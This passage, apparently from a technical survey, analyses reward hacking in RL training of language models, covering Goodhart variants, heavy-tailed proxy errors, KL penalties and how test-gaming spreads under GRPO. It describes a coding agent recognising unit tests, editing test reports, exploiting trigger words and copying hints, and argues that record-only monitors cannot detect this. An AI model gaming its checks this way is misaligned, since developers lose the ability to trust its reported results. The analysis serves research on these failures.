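In a second result, Wang and Huang assume that $T$ tools create at least $T+\alpha T(T-1)/2$ qualities worth checking, because a fraction $\alpha$ of the pairs of tools can interact. If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and the company can afford one check per tool, it covers at most 10 of 19 qualities with ten tools and 100 of 1,090 with a hundred. Coverage falls towards zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang conclude that gaming gets worse without bound, but their proof doesn't establish this, because the earlier result doesn't compare different levels of coverage and many of the unchecked interactions may hardly matter.

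Wang and Huang present as conjectures, not theorems, their further ideas about agents capable enough to weaken the evaluation itself.

### Adding the missing quality to the reward

Rewarding an omitted quality is the obvious fix, but it can go wrong when that quality is easier to achieve than the main one, as Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) show in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. Suppose a quick guess is always brief and is right 10% of the time, while a full solution is right 91% of the time and brief 10% of the time. If correctness and brevity each earn 1, the guess earns 1.10 on average and the full solution 1.01. Li and colleagues prove that GRPO, with sampling noise averaged out, then converges on guessing from any starting mix of the two. This theorem is not very surprising, since guessing has the higher average reward in this setup, and the paper's experiments are stronger evidence.

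Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on mathematics problems and measured how often at least one of four attempts was right. When they rewarded only correctness, the success rate was 63%. When they added an equal reward for answers under 200 tokens, the rate was 22% and answers were about nine tokens long. In a programming version of the experiment, adding a reward for running in under 60 milliseconds cut the success rate from 59% to 35%.

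Giving the added reward a smaller weight is unreliable under GRPO. If a group of eight rollouts contains no correct answers and two brief ones, the brief ones get an advantage of +1.73 whether the reward for brevity is 0.5 or 0.01, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. Rewarding only answers that were both correct and brief also failed in the mathematics test (22%), presumably because correct long solutions then received no reward.

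The successful approach rewarded correctness and added a bonus for brevity only when the answer was correct. It scored 58% on mathematics and 60% on programming, and its mathematics answers were 44% shorter than with a reward for correctness alone. The bonus depends on the correctness check, however, so a coding agent that recognises the tests would receive both rewards.

Adding rewards together can work. In *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) first rewarded a model only for code without detectable defects, and it learned to submit empty programs or comments. They then averaged that reward with the unit-test pass rate, and the resulting models mostly did better than other methods on function and quality together. The new reward also gave −1 to any program that didn't run, which may have removed some of the easy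 ways to game it.

### Do the qualities really compete?

These budget models all assume that more of one quality leaves less for another. Economists call such tasks substitutes. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan, 2026) gives the usual definition, in which two tasks are substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost.

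Robeyns and Aitchison (2025) ran a small test in *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO*, training three models on 200 programming problems with and without a reward for code quality, as scored by automatic analysers.

| Model | Change in quality score | Change in correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | +0.112 | +0.123 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.035 | +0.008 |
| OLMo 2 1B | +0.073 | −0.088 |

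The two qualities rose together in the Qwen model and seem to have conflicted in the smallest one, although the paper's conclusion reports no loss of correctness. Human judges preferred the Qwen model's quality-trained code in 79% of 159 comparisons, so the gain wasn't just an artefact of the analysers. But three small models are limited evidence, and the experiment doesn't show whether training on correctness alone makes code less readable, as the theory predicts.

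*Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviewed 628 studies of methods for improving generated code, only 70 of which measured any quality beyond the one they targeted. In Kadam's own tests, repeatedly revising code to satisfy an analyser reduced correctness by up to 10 percentage points on an old benchmark that the models had probably seen in training. On newer contest problems, no method changed correctness by more than the margin of error.

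Kadam also found that more capable models write more secure and maintainable code, though not more efficient code. A budget model can produce this pattern even though its goals compete. The agent with $\lambda=0.5$ puts a fifth of its budget into readability, so doubling the budget to 20 raises readability from 2 to 4, which is still below the ideal 10. Testing for competition requires holding the budget fixed, so the modeller has to specify what the budget is, such as the length of the answer, the time spent reasoning or the capacity of the model.

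If qualities help each other, leaving one out of the reward can do little or no harm. Suppose each unit of effort on correctness also brings a quarter of a unit of readability, perhaps because well-organised code is easier to get right. An agent that puts all 10 units into correctness then produces a true value of 4.74, compared with 4.83 for the best possible split. The loss from omitting readability has shrunk from 1.31 to 0.09. Once the spillover reaches about 0.38, putting everything into correctness is also best for the company, so the loss is zero. Wang and Huang say that correlation between qualities reduces under-investment but doesn't eliminate it unless the correlation is perfect, whereas in this example a modest spillover is enough to eliminate it.

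The theorem about omitted attributes doesn't apply here either. Its proof assumes the agent can gain correctness by giving up readability, but here readability can't fall below the level that work on correctness produces. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula supports the same conclusion. When effort on the measured task makes the other task easier, $C_{12}$ is negative, and the principal should pay more for the measured task than it is worth by itself.

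A spillover measured before training may not last, though. A modeller can treat correctness on the tested inputs and correctness on all other inputs as two attributes and reward only the first. For an honest programmer, the two are close complements, since code that handles the tested inputs usually handles the rest. If an agent passes by recognising the tests, the spillover is zero. Recognising the tests may also take less effort than solving the task, so giving the agent more resources wouldn't remove the incentive to do it.

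## Choosing assumptions about the proxy's errors

The worst-case bounds allow the proxy's errors to fall exactly on the outputs that training favours. A modeller who wants a less pessimistic answer has to assume a distribution for the errors and say how they relate to the true reward. Two assumptions that fit the same data can lead to opposite conclusions about how hard to optimise.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimisation breaks the relationship between a proxy and a goal.

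| Variant | Mechanism | With the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for error | The top scorer among 100 submissions probably has bugs that the tests happen to miss |
| Extremal | Selection reaches a region where the usual relationship no longer holds | Passing goes with correctness in ordinary code, but not in code no programmer would write |
| Causal | Acting on the proxy breaks the link that made it informative | Careful programmers write more comments, but rewarding comments doesn't make code correct |
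| Adversarial | Another agent with different goals exploits the proxy | An agent that wants a pass edits the test report |

These mechanisms often occur together. Code that recognises the test inputs may be an extremal failure if the agent stumbles on it, and an adversarial one if the agent works out how to get a pass. The mathematics depends on the variant. Modelling a causal failure requires a diagram of what influences what, and modelling an adversarial one requires an account of the other agent's aims and abilities. The first two variants mainly require an assumption about the errors.

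*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of their own environment, says the regressional variant seems the easiest to beat because one can "just use Bayes", which means discounting a high score by the error it probably contains. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) predicts that causal failures will look much like regressional ones in its experiments. For example, if informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting by its score then gives longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, its experiments probably don't capture adversarial failures, because its models were too weak to manipulate the proxy.

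### Three error distributions with the same correlation

Suppose a reward model scores the coding agent's submissions on an open-ended scale. Write the score as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the submission's true value and $X$ is the error. Let $V$ and $X$ be independent standard normal variables, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If a submission scores 4, the two parts are interchangeable, so each has an expected value of 2. More generally,

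$$\mathbb E[V\mid U=u]=\frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,u,$$

where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$ are the variances. The score exaggerates the value of every high-scoring submission, but a higher score still means a better submission on average.

The next table shows expected true values when only the shape of the error distribution changes. The distribution of $V$ and the error's mean and variance stay the same. The Laplace distribution falls off exponentially on both sides. The power-law error has density $2/(\pi(1+x^2)^2)$, which falls off like $x^{-4}$.

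| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.34 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 1.41 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 1.41 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 1.41 | 0.20 |

With power-law error, the expected true value falls back towards 0, the average of all submissions. A score of 10 could come from a good submission with a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or from an average submission with an error of 10. The good submission is about 70 billion times as likely as the average one if the error is normal, but the average one is about 18,000 times as likely if the error follows a power law.

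Bayes' rule still works with power-law error, but a company that uses it should now prefer a submission that scores 4 to one that scores 10. A company that assumed normal errors would choose the 10. It couldn't find its mistake by checking the correlation between score and true value, which is 0.71 in all three cases.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that the same three outcomes occur whenever the true reward is bounded and the error is independent of it. They study best-of-N selection, which samples $N$ outputs from a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As $N$ grows, the expected true reward approaches its maximum with normal error, levels off with Laplace error, and returns to the average with power-law error.

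The true reward can take a very large $N$ to return to its average. In the simulations, it had clearly fallen by $N=512$ when the errors had the heaviest tails, whatever its correlation with the score. With a milder power law, it had not fallen at all by then, although in theory it eventually must.

### When the correlation weakens and when it reverses

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the correlation between score and true value among only the top-scoring outputs. With normal errors, this correlation falls towards zero as selection gets stricter, but very slowly. In the example above, it is 0.71 among all submissions, 0.30 among the top 1% and 0.19 among the top millionth. The score becomes a poor guide to which shortlisted submission is best, but a stricter shortlist still has a higher average true value. If the error is exponential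 and the true value is uniform between 0 and 1, the correlation reaches zero at some threshold, and stricter selection beyond that no longer changes the average true value.

With power-law errors, the correlation can become negative. Suppose the error's density falls off like $x^{-4}$, and the company keeps only submissions that score above 10. A submission with a true value of 0 then needs an error above 10. Such errors average 15, so the kept submissions with a true value of 0 score 15 on average. A submission with a true value of 1 needs an error above only 9. Those errors average 13.5, so the kept submissions with a true value of 1 score 14.5 on average. Among the kept submissions, the worse ones therefore have higher scores on average.

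For a density that falls off like $x^{-\beta}$ and a high enough threshold $m$, the formula is

$$\mathbb E[U\mid U\ge m,\,V=v]=m+\frac{m-v}{\beta-2},$$

which decreases as $v$ increases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation can fall to about −0.5. As selection becomes stricter still, it returns to zero and the expected true value returns to the overall average.

They draw a rough rule from this about how selective one can safely be. If the score and the true value have a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about the top half of outputs may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, one can safely keep just the top 14%, and keeping just the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule assumes a bounded true value and power-law errors, so it is very cautious for a score with normal errors. If the true value also follows a power law, the result depends on which tail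 is heavier. When the true value has the heavier tail, the correlation between score and true value among the top outputs approaches 1. In one example where the error had the heavier tail, harm began only when keeping about the top one in four million outputs.

### Why a KL penalty can fail with heavy tails

Developers who train on a score usually rely on a KL penalty to limit the damage from the score's errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove that the penalty can fail completely if the errors have a heavy tail. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, so that $e^{cx}\,P(X>x)$ grows without limit for every $c>0$.

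Suppose the reference policy's scores average 0 and exceed a high threshold $t$ with probability $t^{-a}$, where $a>1$. A new policy raises the total probability of outputs scoring above $t$ to $t^{-1/2}$, keeps their relative frequencies the same, and lowers the probabilities of all other outputs proportionally. Each output above the threshold scores more than $t$, so the average score rises by at least about $t\times t^{-1/2}=\sqrt t$.

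Within each of the two groups, every output's probability changes by the same factor. The KL divergence therefore has only two terms:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=t^{-1/2}\ln\frac{t^{-1/2}}{t^{-a}}+(1-t^{-1/2})\ln\frac{1-t^{-1/2}}{1-t^{-a}}.$$

The second term is negative, so the divergence is less than the first term, $(a-\tfrac12)\ln t/\sqrt t$. Since $\sqrt t$ grows faster than $\ln t$, the divergence goes to zero while the gain in the proxy goes to infinity. For $a=3$ the numbers are as follows.

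| Threshold $t$ | Share of outputs above it | Proxy gain, at least about | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 1.06 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.034 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.0045 |

The proxy reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence therefore has no upper limit, however large $\beta$ is. Meanwhile the true value barely improves. In the last row, 99.99% of the outputs still follow the reference policy's distribution, and if the true value has a light tail, so small a divergence can't raise its average much. (The chi-squared penalty described earlier would be about $10^{16}$ in that row.)

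Kwa and colleagues prove this for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. They also extend it to language models, where a policy can produce any reweighting of whole texts by adjusting its token probabilities. This is possible because each token is added to the existing text and the reward depends only on the finished text.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not produce them. Kwa and colleagues think both the reward and the divergence will more likely grow large. To test whether the pattern can occur in practice, they trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, on a reward with an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". The training software adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence near 0.5. The proxy reward still passed a billion and the model produced text full of "the", which clipping the reward would have prevented.

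Unit tests that give a reward of 0 or 1 produce no tail, so they can't cause this kind of failure. The failure might occur if the company rewarded the agent for speed, measured as the old running time divided by the new one. That ratio has no upper limit if the agent can push the measured time close to zero.

### What light tails guarantee

With light tails, a small divergence allows only a small gain. If the reference policy's scores are standard normal, raising their average by $\delta$ requires a divergence of at least $\delta^2/2$. The divergence of 0.0045 in the last row of the table therefore allows a gain of at most 0.095, compared with at least 10,000 in the power-law example.

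Kwa and colleagues also prove that if $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, and $V$ has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy's expected true value grow without limit. This policy multiplies each output's reference probability by a factor proportional to $e^{U/\beta}$, which equals $e^{V/\beta}\times e^{X/\beta}$. Because the error is independent of the true value, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of $V$, so the company gets the same true value as if it had trained on $V$ directly.

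This argument requires tails that fall faster than every exponential. Exponential tails are also light under the paper's definition, but they make the average of $e^{U/\beta}$ infinite when $\beta$ is small enough, so no optimal policy exists.

The paper finds the same contrast between heavy and light tails when someone keeps only the outputs that score above a threshold, so the problem isn't specific to KL divergence. The reassuring result for light tails also requires independence in this case.

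### When errors depend on the true value

Light tails don't help much if the errors are larger for some outputs than for others. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which $V$ is standard normal and the error is normal with standard deviation 2 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value. But a very high score almost always comes from an output in this middle range with a large error, so the expected true value approaches a finite limit as the score rises. The paper gives this limit as 0. The correct limit is 1, because outputs with $V$ near 1 need slightly less error to reach a given score than others in the range, and they make up nearly all of the outputs with extreme scores. Even with the corrected limit, the example shows that unbiased, light-tailed errors don't guarantee that selecting for higher scores will keep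 raising the expected true value.

A similar problem could easily affect code. Wrong submissions include programs that don't run as well as polished programs with one subtle bug, so a reward model's scores may vary more for wrong submissions than for correct ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both kinds of score are normal, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers vary more, extra samples help at first and then hurt. The wrong answers catch up at roughly $n^\star$ samples, where

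$$\ln n^\star=\frac12\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^{2}.$$

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, $n^\star$ is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it is about 3,000. A modest error in estimating the spread can therefore change $n^\star$ by a factor of several hundred.

Selecting outputs by their proxy scores can give worse results than picking one at random. Gui and colleagues prove this for normally distributed errors whose variance is greatest at a below-average true reward. In one of their simulations where selection failed, the proxy still had a rank accuracy of 0.83. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has the same mean and variance at every true value, but a heavier tail for worse outputs. In that case, stricter selection lowers the expected true value without limit.

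Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that dependence between the true value and the error can also be harmless. If the two are jointly normal and the true value varies more, the expected true value keeps rising with the score, whatever their correlation. But in their heavy-tailed example, where worse outputs tend to have larger errors, selection for high scores drives the true value to its minimum. This happens faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what the independent case suggests.

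Without assuming independence, Yano and colleagues get a specific prediction from two means and two standard deviations. A commenter on *catastrophic goodhart in rl with kl penalty*, the post that preceded the paper by Kwa and colleagues, therefore went too far in concluding that without independence "we can predict effectively nothing". But a modeller who drops the assumption has to say what form the dependence takes and find data to check it.

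### Measuring tails in reward models

Kwa and colleagues measured two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. Both models scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. To judge the tails of the score distributions, the researchers plotted the sorted scores against the values expected from normal and exponential distributions. They also applied the Hill estimator, which uses the highest scores to estimate how heavy a power-law tail is. The estimate should stabilize if the tail follows a power law.

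Pythia's scores for random tokens looked roughly normal. Starling's scores for text generated by Llama did too, and the Hill estimate for them never stabilised. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The paper gives more weight to the results for Llama's text, because a chat model is a more realistic reference policy than one that generates random tokens.

Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found scored only about 2.2, and Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward.

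This is fairly good evidence that these two reward models lack the heavy tails needed for catastrophic Goodhart, at least among outputs that ordinary sampling or this search can reach. It doesn't rule out exceptions too rare to appear in 16,000 texts. The experiments also measured the score rather than the error. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error, because another heavy tail would have to cancel out a heavy-tailed error for the score to look light-tailed, which Kwa and colleagues consider unlikely.

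The measurements don't test whether errors are independent of true value, and there is evidence that they aren't. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that optimising small reward models eventually lowers true performance, which independent light-tailed errors would not cause. Kwa and colleagues think dependence is the most likely explanation, but also mention that OpenAI's reward models might have heavier tails than open ones.

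### Later measurements

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, also say that open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. To create heavy tails, they raised a reward model's scores to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping their signs. When they trained a model with GRPO and a KL penalty, its score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. The score was much more stable with penalties that respond more strongly to large probability ratios.

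The transformation doesn't change how outputs rank, so best-of-N would choose the same outputs before and after it. The heaviness of the score's tail therefore matters for training with a KL penalty, but it alone isn't enough to determine whether best-of-N is safe. Zhang and colleagues also report heavier upper tails when they train a policy to exploit a reward model's weaknesses, so measurements taken before training may not apply to the outputs of the trained policy.

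*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) computed Hill estimates for 500 prompts with 1,024 responses each and found tails ranging from light to heavy. This doesn't contradict the earlier measurements, because *Best-of-Tails* rescales scores to between 0 and 1 and calls a tail heavy when many responses score near the maximum.

Gui and colleagues measured the average true reward at each rank of the proxy score, which is more directly relevant to best-of-N. When $N$ is 64, for example, nearly half of the chosen outputs come from the top 1% of scores, so an error confined to that 1% can matter a great deal while hardly affecting the average accuracy. They examined 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, using public sets of 32 responses per prompt whose correctness was already known. Cases where more samples made the results worse were rare, and all were in code generation. These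 cases are a reason for caution with a coding agent, but 32 responses can't show what would happen with hundreds.

### Errors of a pass-or-fail test

The unit tests need a different model because their errors are bounded and depend entirely on the true reward. A submission that passes without working has an error of +1, which is possible only when its true reward is 0. All passing submissions earn the same reward, so the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies their probabilities under the reference policy by the same factor. If the reference policy writes 600 working solutions for every submission that passes by recognising the tests, the optimal policy keeps that ratio at any penalty strength. An agent that learns to recognise the tests nearly every time, on tasks it could have solved, has therefore not reached this optimum. To explain its behaviour, a modeller has to describe how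 training proceeded as well as the errors in the reward.

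## Modelling how training makes gaming more common

To explain why an agent that can solve most of its tasks ends up recognising the tests nearly every time, a modeller has to follow training update by update, because a KL-penalised optimum doesn't explain it. The modeller first has to decide what an update acts on. An update that makes one working solution more likely also makes similar attempts more likely, including some that will fail. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, therefore define a strategy as a group of rollouts that training strengthens or weakens together. When they sorted a model's correct answers to mathematics problems by method, answers that used the same method reinforced each other much more than answers that used different methods.

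On this view, the coding agent chooses between two behaviours. An honest attempt passes the tests 60% of the time, while cheating by recognising the tests always passes. This difference in pass rates gives cheating a selective advantage of 0.4, even though a working solution earns the same reward as a cheat.

### Two growth rules

A softmax policy gives each behaviour $i$ a score $\theta_i$ and a probability $\pi_i$ proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. The research group Geodesic derives the update for such a policy. Each score rises at a rate of

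$$\pi_i\,(r_i-\bar r),$$

where $r_i$ is the behaviour's average reward and $\bar r$ is the average over the whole policy. Common behaviours move faster because training samples them more often.

Let $p$ be the share of rollouts that recognise the tests and $\Delta$ their selective advantage. Recognising the tests earns $(1-p)\Delta$ more than the average, and an honest attempt earns $p\Delta$ less. The first score therefore rises at a rate of $p(1-p)\Delta$ and the second falls at the same rate. The log-odds are the difference between the two scores, so

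$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=2p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

Population biologists use a different rule, the replicator equation, to describe how an inherited type spreads. The type's share grows at a rate of $p(r-\bar r)$, which here is $p(1-p)\Delta$. To convert this into a change in log-odds, divide by $p(1-p)$, and only the selective advantage is left:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\Delta.$$

Both equations can be solved exactly. If the odds against the behaviour start at $o$ to 1, the time the behaviour takes to reach a share of one half is $(o-1/o+2\ln o)/(2\Delta)$ under the softmax rule and $\ln o/\Delta$ under the replicator rule. The next table gives the results for $\Delta=0.4$ and a learning rate of 1.

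| Starting share | Softmax gradient | Replicator equation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31 | 7.4 |
| 0.1% | 1,266 | 17.3 |
| Ratio | 41 | 2.3 |

Under the softmax rule, a cheat that starts at a 0.1% share takes about 41 times as long to reach 50% as one that starts at 5%. There is also little warning before it becomes common. Halfway through the time it takes to reach 50%, its share is still only 0.2%, and the rise from 10% to 50% takes the last 1.3% of the time. Under the replicator rule, its share would already be 3% at the halfway point.

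### Which rule applies

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive both rules for GRPO. Plain GRPO follows the softmax rule, with the selective advantage divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. They get the replicator rule by having each update maximise the expected advantage minus a KL penalty. This penalty measures distance from the current policy, whereas the usual one measures distance from a fixed reference policy. The resulting update multiplies each behaviour's probability by $e^{\eta A}$, where $A$ is its advantage and $\eta$ the step size, so the log-odds change by the same amount however rare the behaviour is.

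Dividing by the standard deviation has little effect when honest attempts pass 60% of the time, but a large one on tasks the agent can't solve, where a rare cheat gets the large advantage described earlier. The ratio in the table then falls from 41 to about 7.6.

A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy gives both rules the same end point. The cheat's log-odds stop growing once they have risen by $\Delta/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the penalty strength. With $\Delta=0.4$ and $\beta=0.1$, the odds multiply by $e^4$, or about 55. A cheat that started at 0.1% stops at 5%, but one that started at 5% stops at 74%. With $\beta=0.01$, both stop very close to 100%. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that a large enough reward gap relative to $\beta$ puts nearly all the probability on one strategy, whether the penalty uses KL or the related Jensen–Shannon divergence.

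This comparison does not show which rule describes a language model. Its behaviours share billions of parameters, so training on one behaviour can change the probability of another, and neither equation includes this effect. But a modeller who fits only the late part of a training curve could mistake one rule for the other and badly misjudge the risk from rare behaviours.

### Starting conditions and luck

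When two behaviours earn the same reward, the replicator rule leaves the ratio between them unchanged. The softmax rule doesn't. If behaviours 1 and 2 both earn the maximum reward $r$, then

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}=(\pi_1-\pi_2)(r-\bar r).$$

As long as some rollouts earn less than $r$, training widens the gap between the more common behaviour and the less common one. Geodesic calls this the rich getting richer. Rad and colleagues find the same effect in GRPO, where the correct method that starts out most common eventually displaces the others.

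An early lead can even outweigh a lower reward for a while. Geodesic considers an agent that can fail, try honestly for an average reward of 0.8, or use an exploit that always earns 1. Suppose it starts by failing 90% of the time, trying honestly 9% of the time and exploiting 1% of the time. The average reward is 0.082, so the honest score rises at a rate of 0.09 × 0.718, about seven times as fast as the exploit's rate of 0.01 × 0.918. But once failures are rare, the only way left to raise the reward is to replace honest attempts with the exploit. In the smooth version of this model, the exploit always wins eventually, and an early lead for honest behaviour only delays it.

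Real training samples a limited number of rollouts, so chance affects the outcome. In Geodesic's simulations, runs from identical starting points ended up with different behaviours, depending on what the agent happened to try in the first few steps. Some starts that looked safe in the smooth version occasionally led to the exploit. Rad and colleagues compare this to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a small population, and show that the fluctuations shrink with the square root of the group size. They also point out that a behaviour with zero probability can never become more common, so an exploit the agent never samples stays harmless however high its reward.

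### Random errors in the verifier

So far, the only error in the reward has been that it gives credit for one known exploit. A simpler assumption is that the verifier makes mistakes at random. It accepts a fixed fraction of correct submissions, the true-positive rate (TPR), and a fixed fraction of incorrect ones, the false-positive rate (FPR). Correct work then has a selective advantage of TPR − FPR. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) explains that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the expected reward common to all submissions and leaves only this difference.

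In Rad and colleagues' model, the outcome depends on the difference between the rate at which tests accept correct programs and the rate at which they accept incorrect ones. If the difference is positive, the share of correct work grows towards 100%. If it is zero, the share doesn't drift. If it is negative, as with tests that accept 50% of correct programs and 60% of incorrect ones, the share falls towards 0%. They checked this by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python with artificial noise in the reward. Accuracy on held-out tasks rose when the difference was positive and fell when it was negative.

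They conclude that noise changes the speed of learning but not its eventual outcome, and estimate that a difference of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. But their equations show that the slowdown depends on whether the verifier rejects correct work. If it never does, halving the difference lengthens the late part of training by only about 40%. If it rejects some, the remaining error falls in proportion to $1/t$ instead of $1/t^2$, so the last few percentage points take far longer.

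### An exploit that always passes

In the example, the unit tests reject every ordinary bug but accept every submission that detects the tests. Their errors are therefore not random, and the false-positive rate depends on how often the agent cheats.

| Share recognising the tests | TPR | FPR | TPR − FPR | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100% | 0.2% | 0.998 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 100% | 71% | 0.29 | 0.30 |
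| 90% | 100% | 96% | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The difference stays positive throughout, and starts close to its maximum, yet the true return falls to almost nothing.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested how much the pattern of a verifier's errors matters. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on sums with decimals, using verifiers they deliberately broke in different ways.

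| Error in the verifier | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts at random | Slower rise, similar final level |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | Slower rise, similar final level |
| Accepts answers close to the right one | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | Levels off too low |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | Collapses to near zero |

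Even rejecting every English answer only slowed training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo got past the language detector by inserting repetitive English words.

The two trigger words had different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. The model added "Certainly" to mostly sound reasoning, but when it used "python", it wrote Python-like code and then made up the output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's conditional advantage, the average advantage that outputs containing it would have received from a perfect verifier. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common triggers with a positive one led to a plateau. Rarer triggers spread if theirs was positive and faded if it was negative.

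That last result doesn't fit well with the two-behaviour equation, which predicts that anything that always passes should grow from any starting share. The equation doesn't account for the way learning to do the sums properly can itself make a trigger less likely. Egashira and colleagues also found that accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer did more damage than accepting them on both sides, although the one-sided verifier made fewer errors at the start. So neither the error rate nor TPR − FPR predicted the outcome.

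These errors were invented, and ordinary weak tests may be less dangerous. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment with naturally weak test suites, all with a positive difference. The share of accepted errors declined in one of three model families, as Rad and colleagues' model predicts, and stayed flat in the other two, even after the researchers doubled the length of training. However, the averages don't show that close to half of the mistaken reward went to programs with real bugs, mostly in tasks that a static check of the code could have identified.

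### When accepted errors crowd out correct work

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, replace the two-behaviour equation with one that allows for shared parameters. They divide submissions into correct ones ($G$), accepted errors ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$), and assume that the verifier accepts all correct work. Let $a$ be the share of submissions it accepts and $q$ the share of accepted submissions that are errors. For each group, a vector $s$ gives the direction of parameter change that raises the group's log-probability fastest. Under exact gradient training,

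$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=a(1-a)\Bigl[(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2\Bigr].$$

The first term, leakage, is positive if changes that favour correct work over rejected work also favour accepted errors over correct work. It is negative if learning to do the task properly reduces these errors. The second term, called hack bias, is never negative. Accepted errors contribute to the update in proportion to their share, so training reinforces them more strongly as they become more common.

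The equation makes it possible to say when the coding agent's cheating should spread, because the two simplest assumptions about its parameters give opposite answers:

- If working solutions, failed attempts and cheats each have their own softmax score, the bracket equals $2q-1$. Cheating then gains on correct work only if it already makes up more than half of the accepted submissions. On a hard task where the agent finds a solution once in a thousand attempts and recognises the tests once in a hundred, it makes up 91%.
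- If working and failed attempts share one score, because they come from the same honest effort, the leakage is zero and the bracket is positive. Cheating then gains from any starting share, at the rate the softmax rule gave earlier.

A real agent lies somewhere between these cases. If it can learn to tell good approaches from bad ones, its honest attempts can grow faster than a rare cheat, but the cheat has the advantage once more practice stops improving those attempts.

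Moya and colleagues tested their predictions on a language model with half a billion parameters. The task was to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending, so copying the hint was enough to pass. The model started from examples that were 30% correct, 30% copied and 40% wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The starting mix favoured cheating, because errors already made up half of the accepted examples. In their simpler simulations, a run in which 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start improved throughout.

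Moya and colleagues prove that looking harder at the training record wouldn't have revealed the problem, using a two-worlds argument like the one for corrupted rewards. The record is the same whether or not some accepted answers are errors, so any monitor that uses only this record raises the alarm equally often in both cases. The proof assumes that nothing in the record carries further information about correctness. An engineer who reads and understands the code adds such information.

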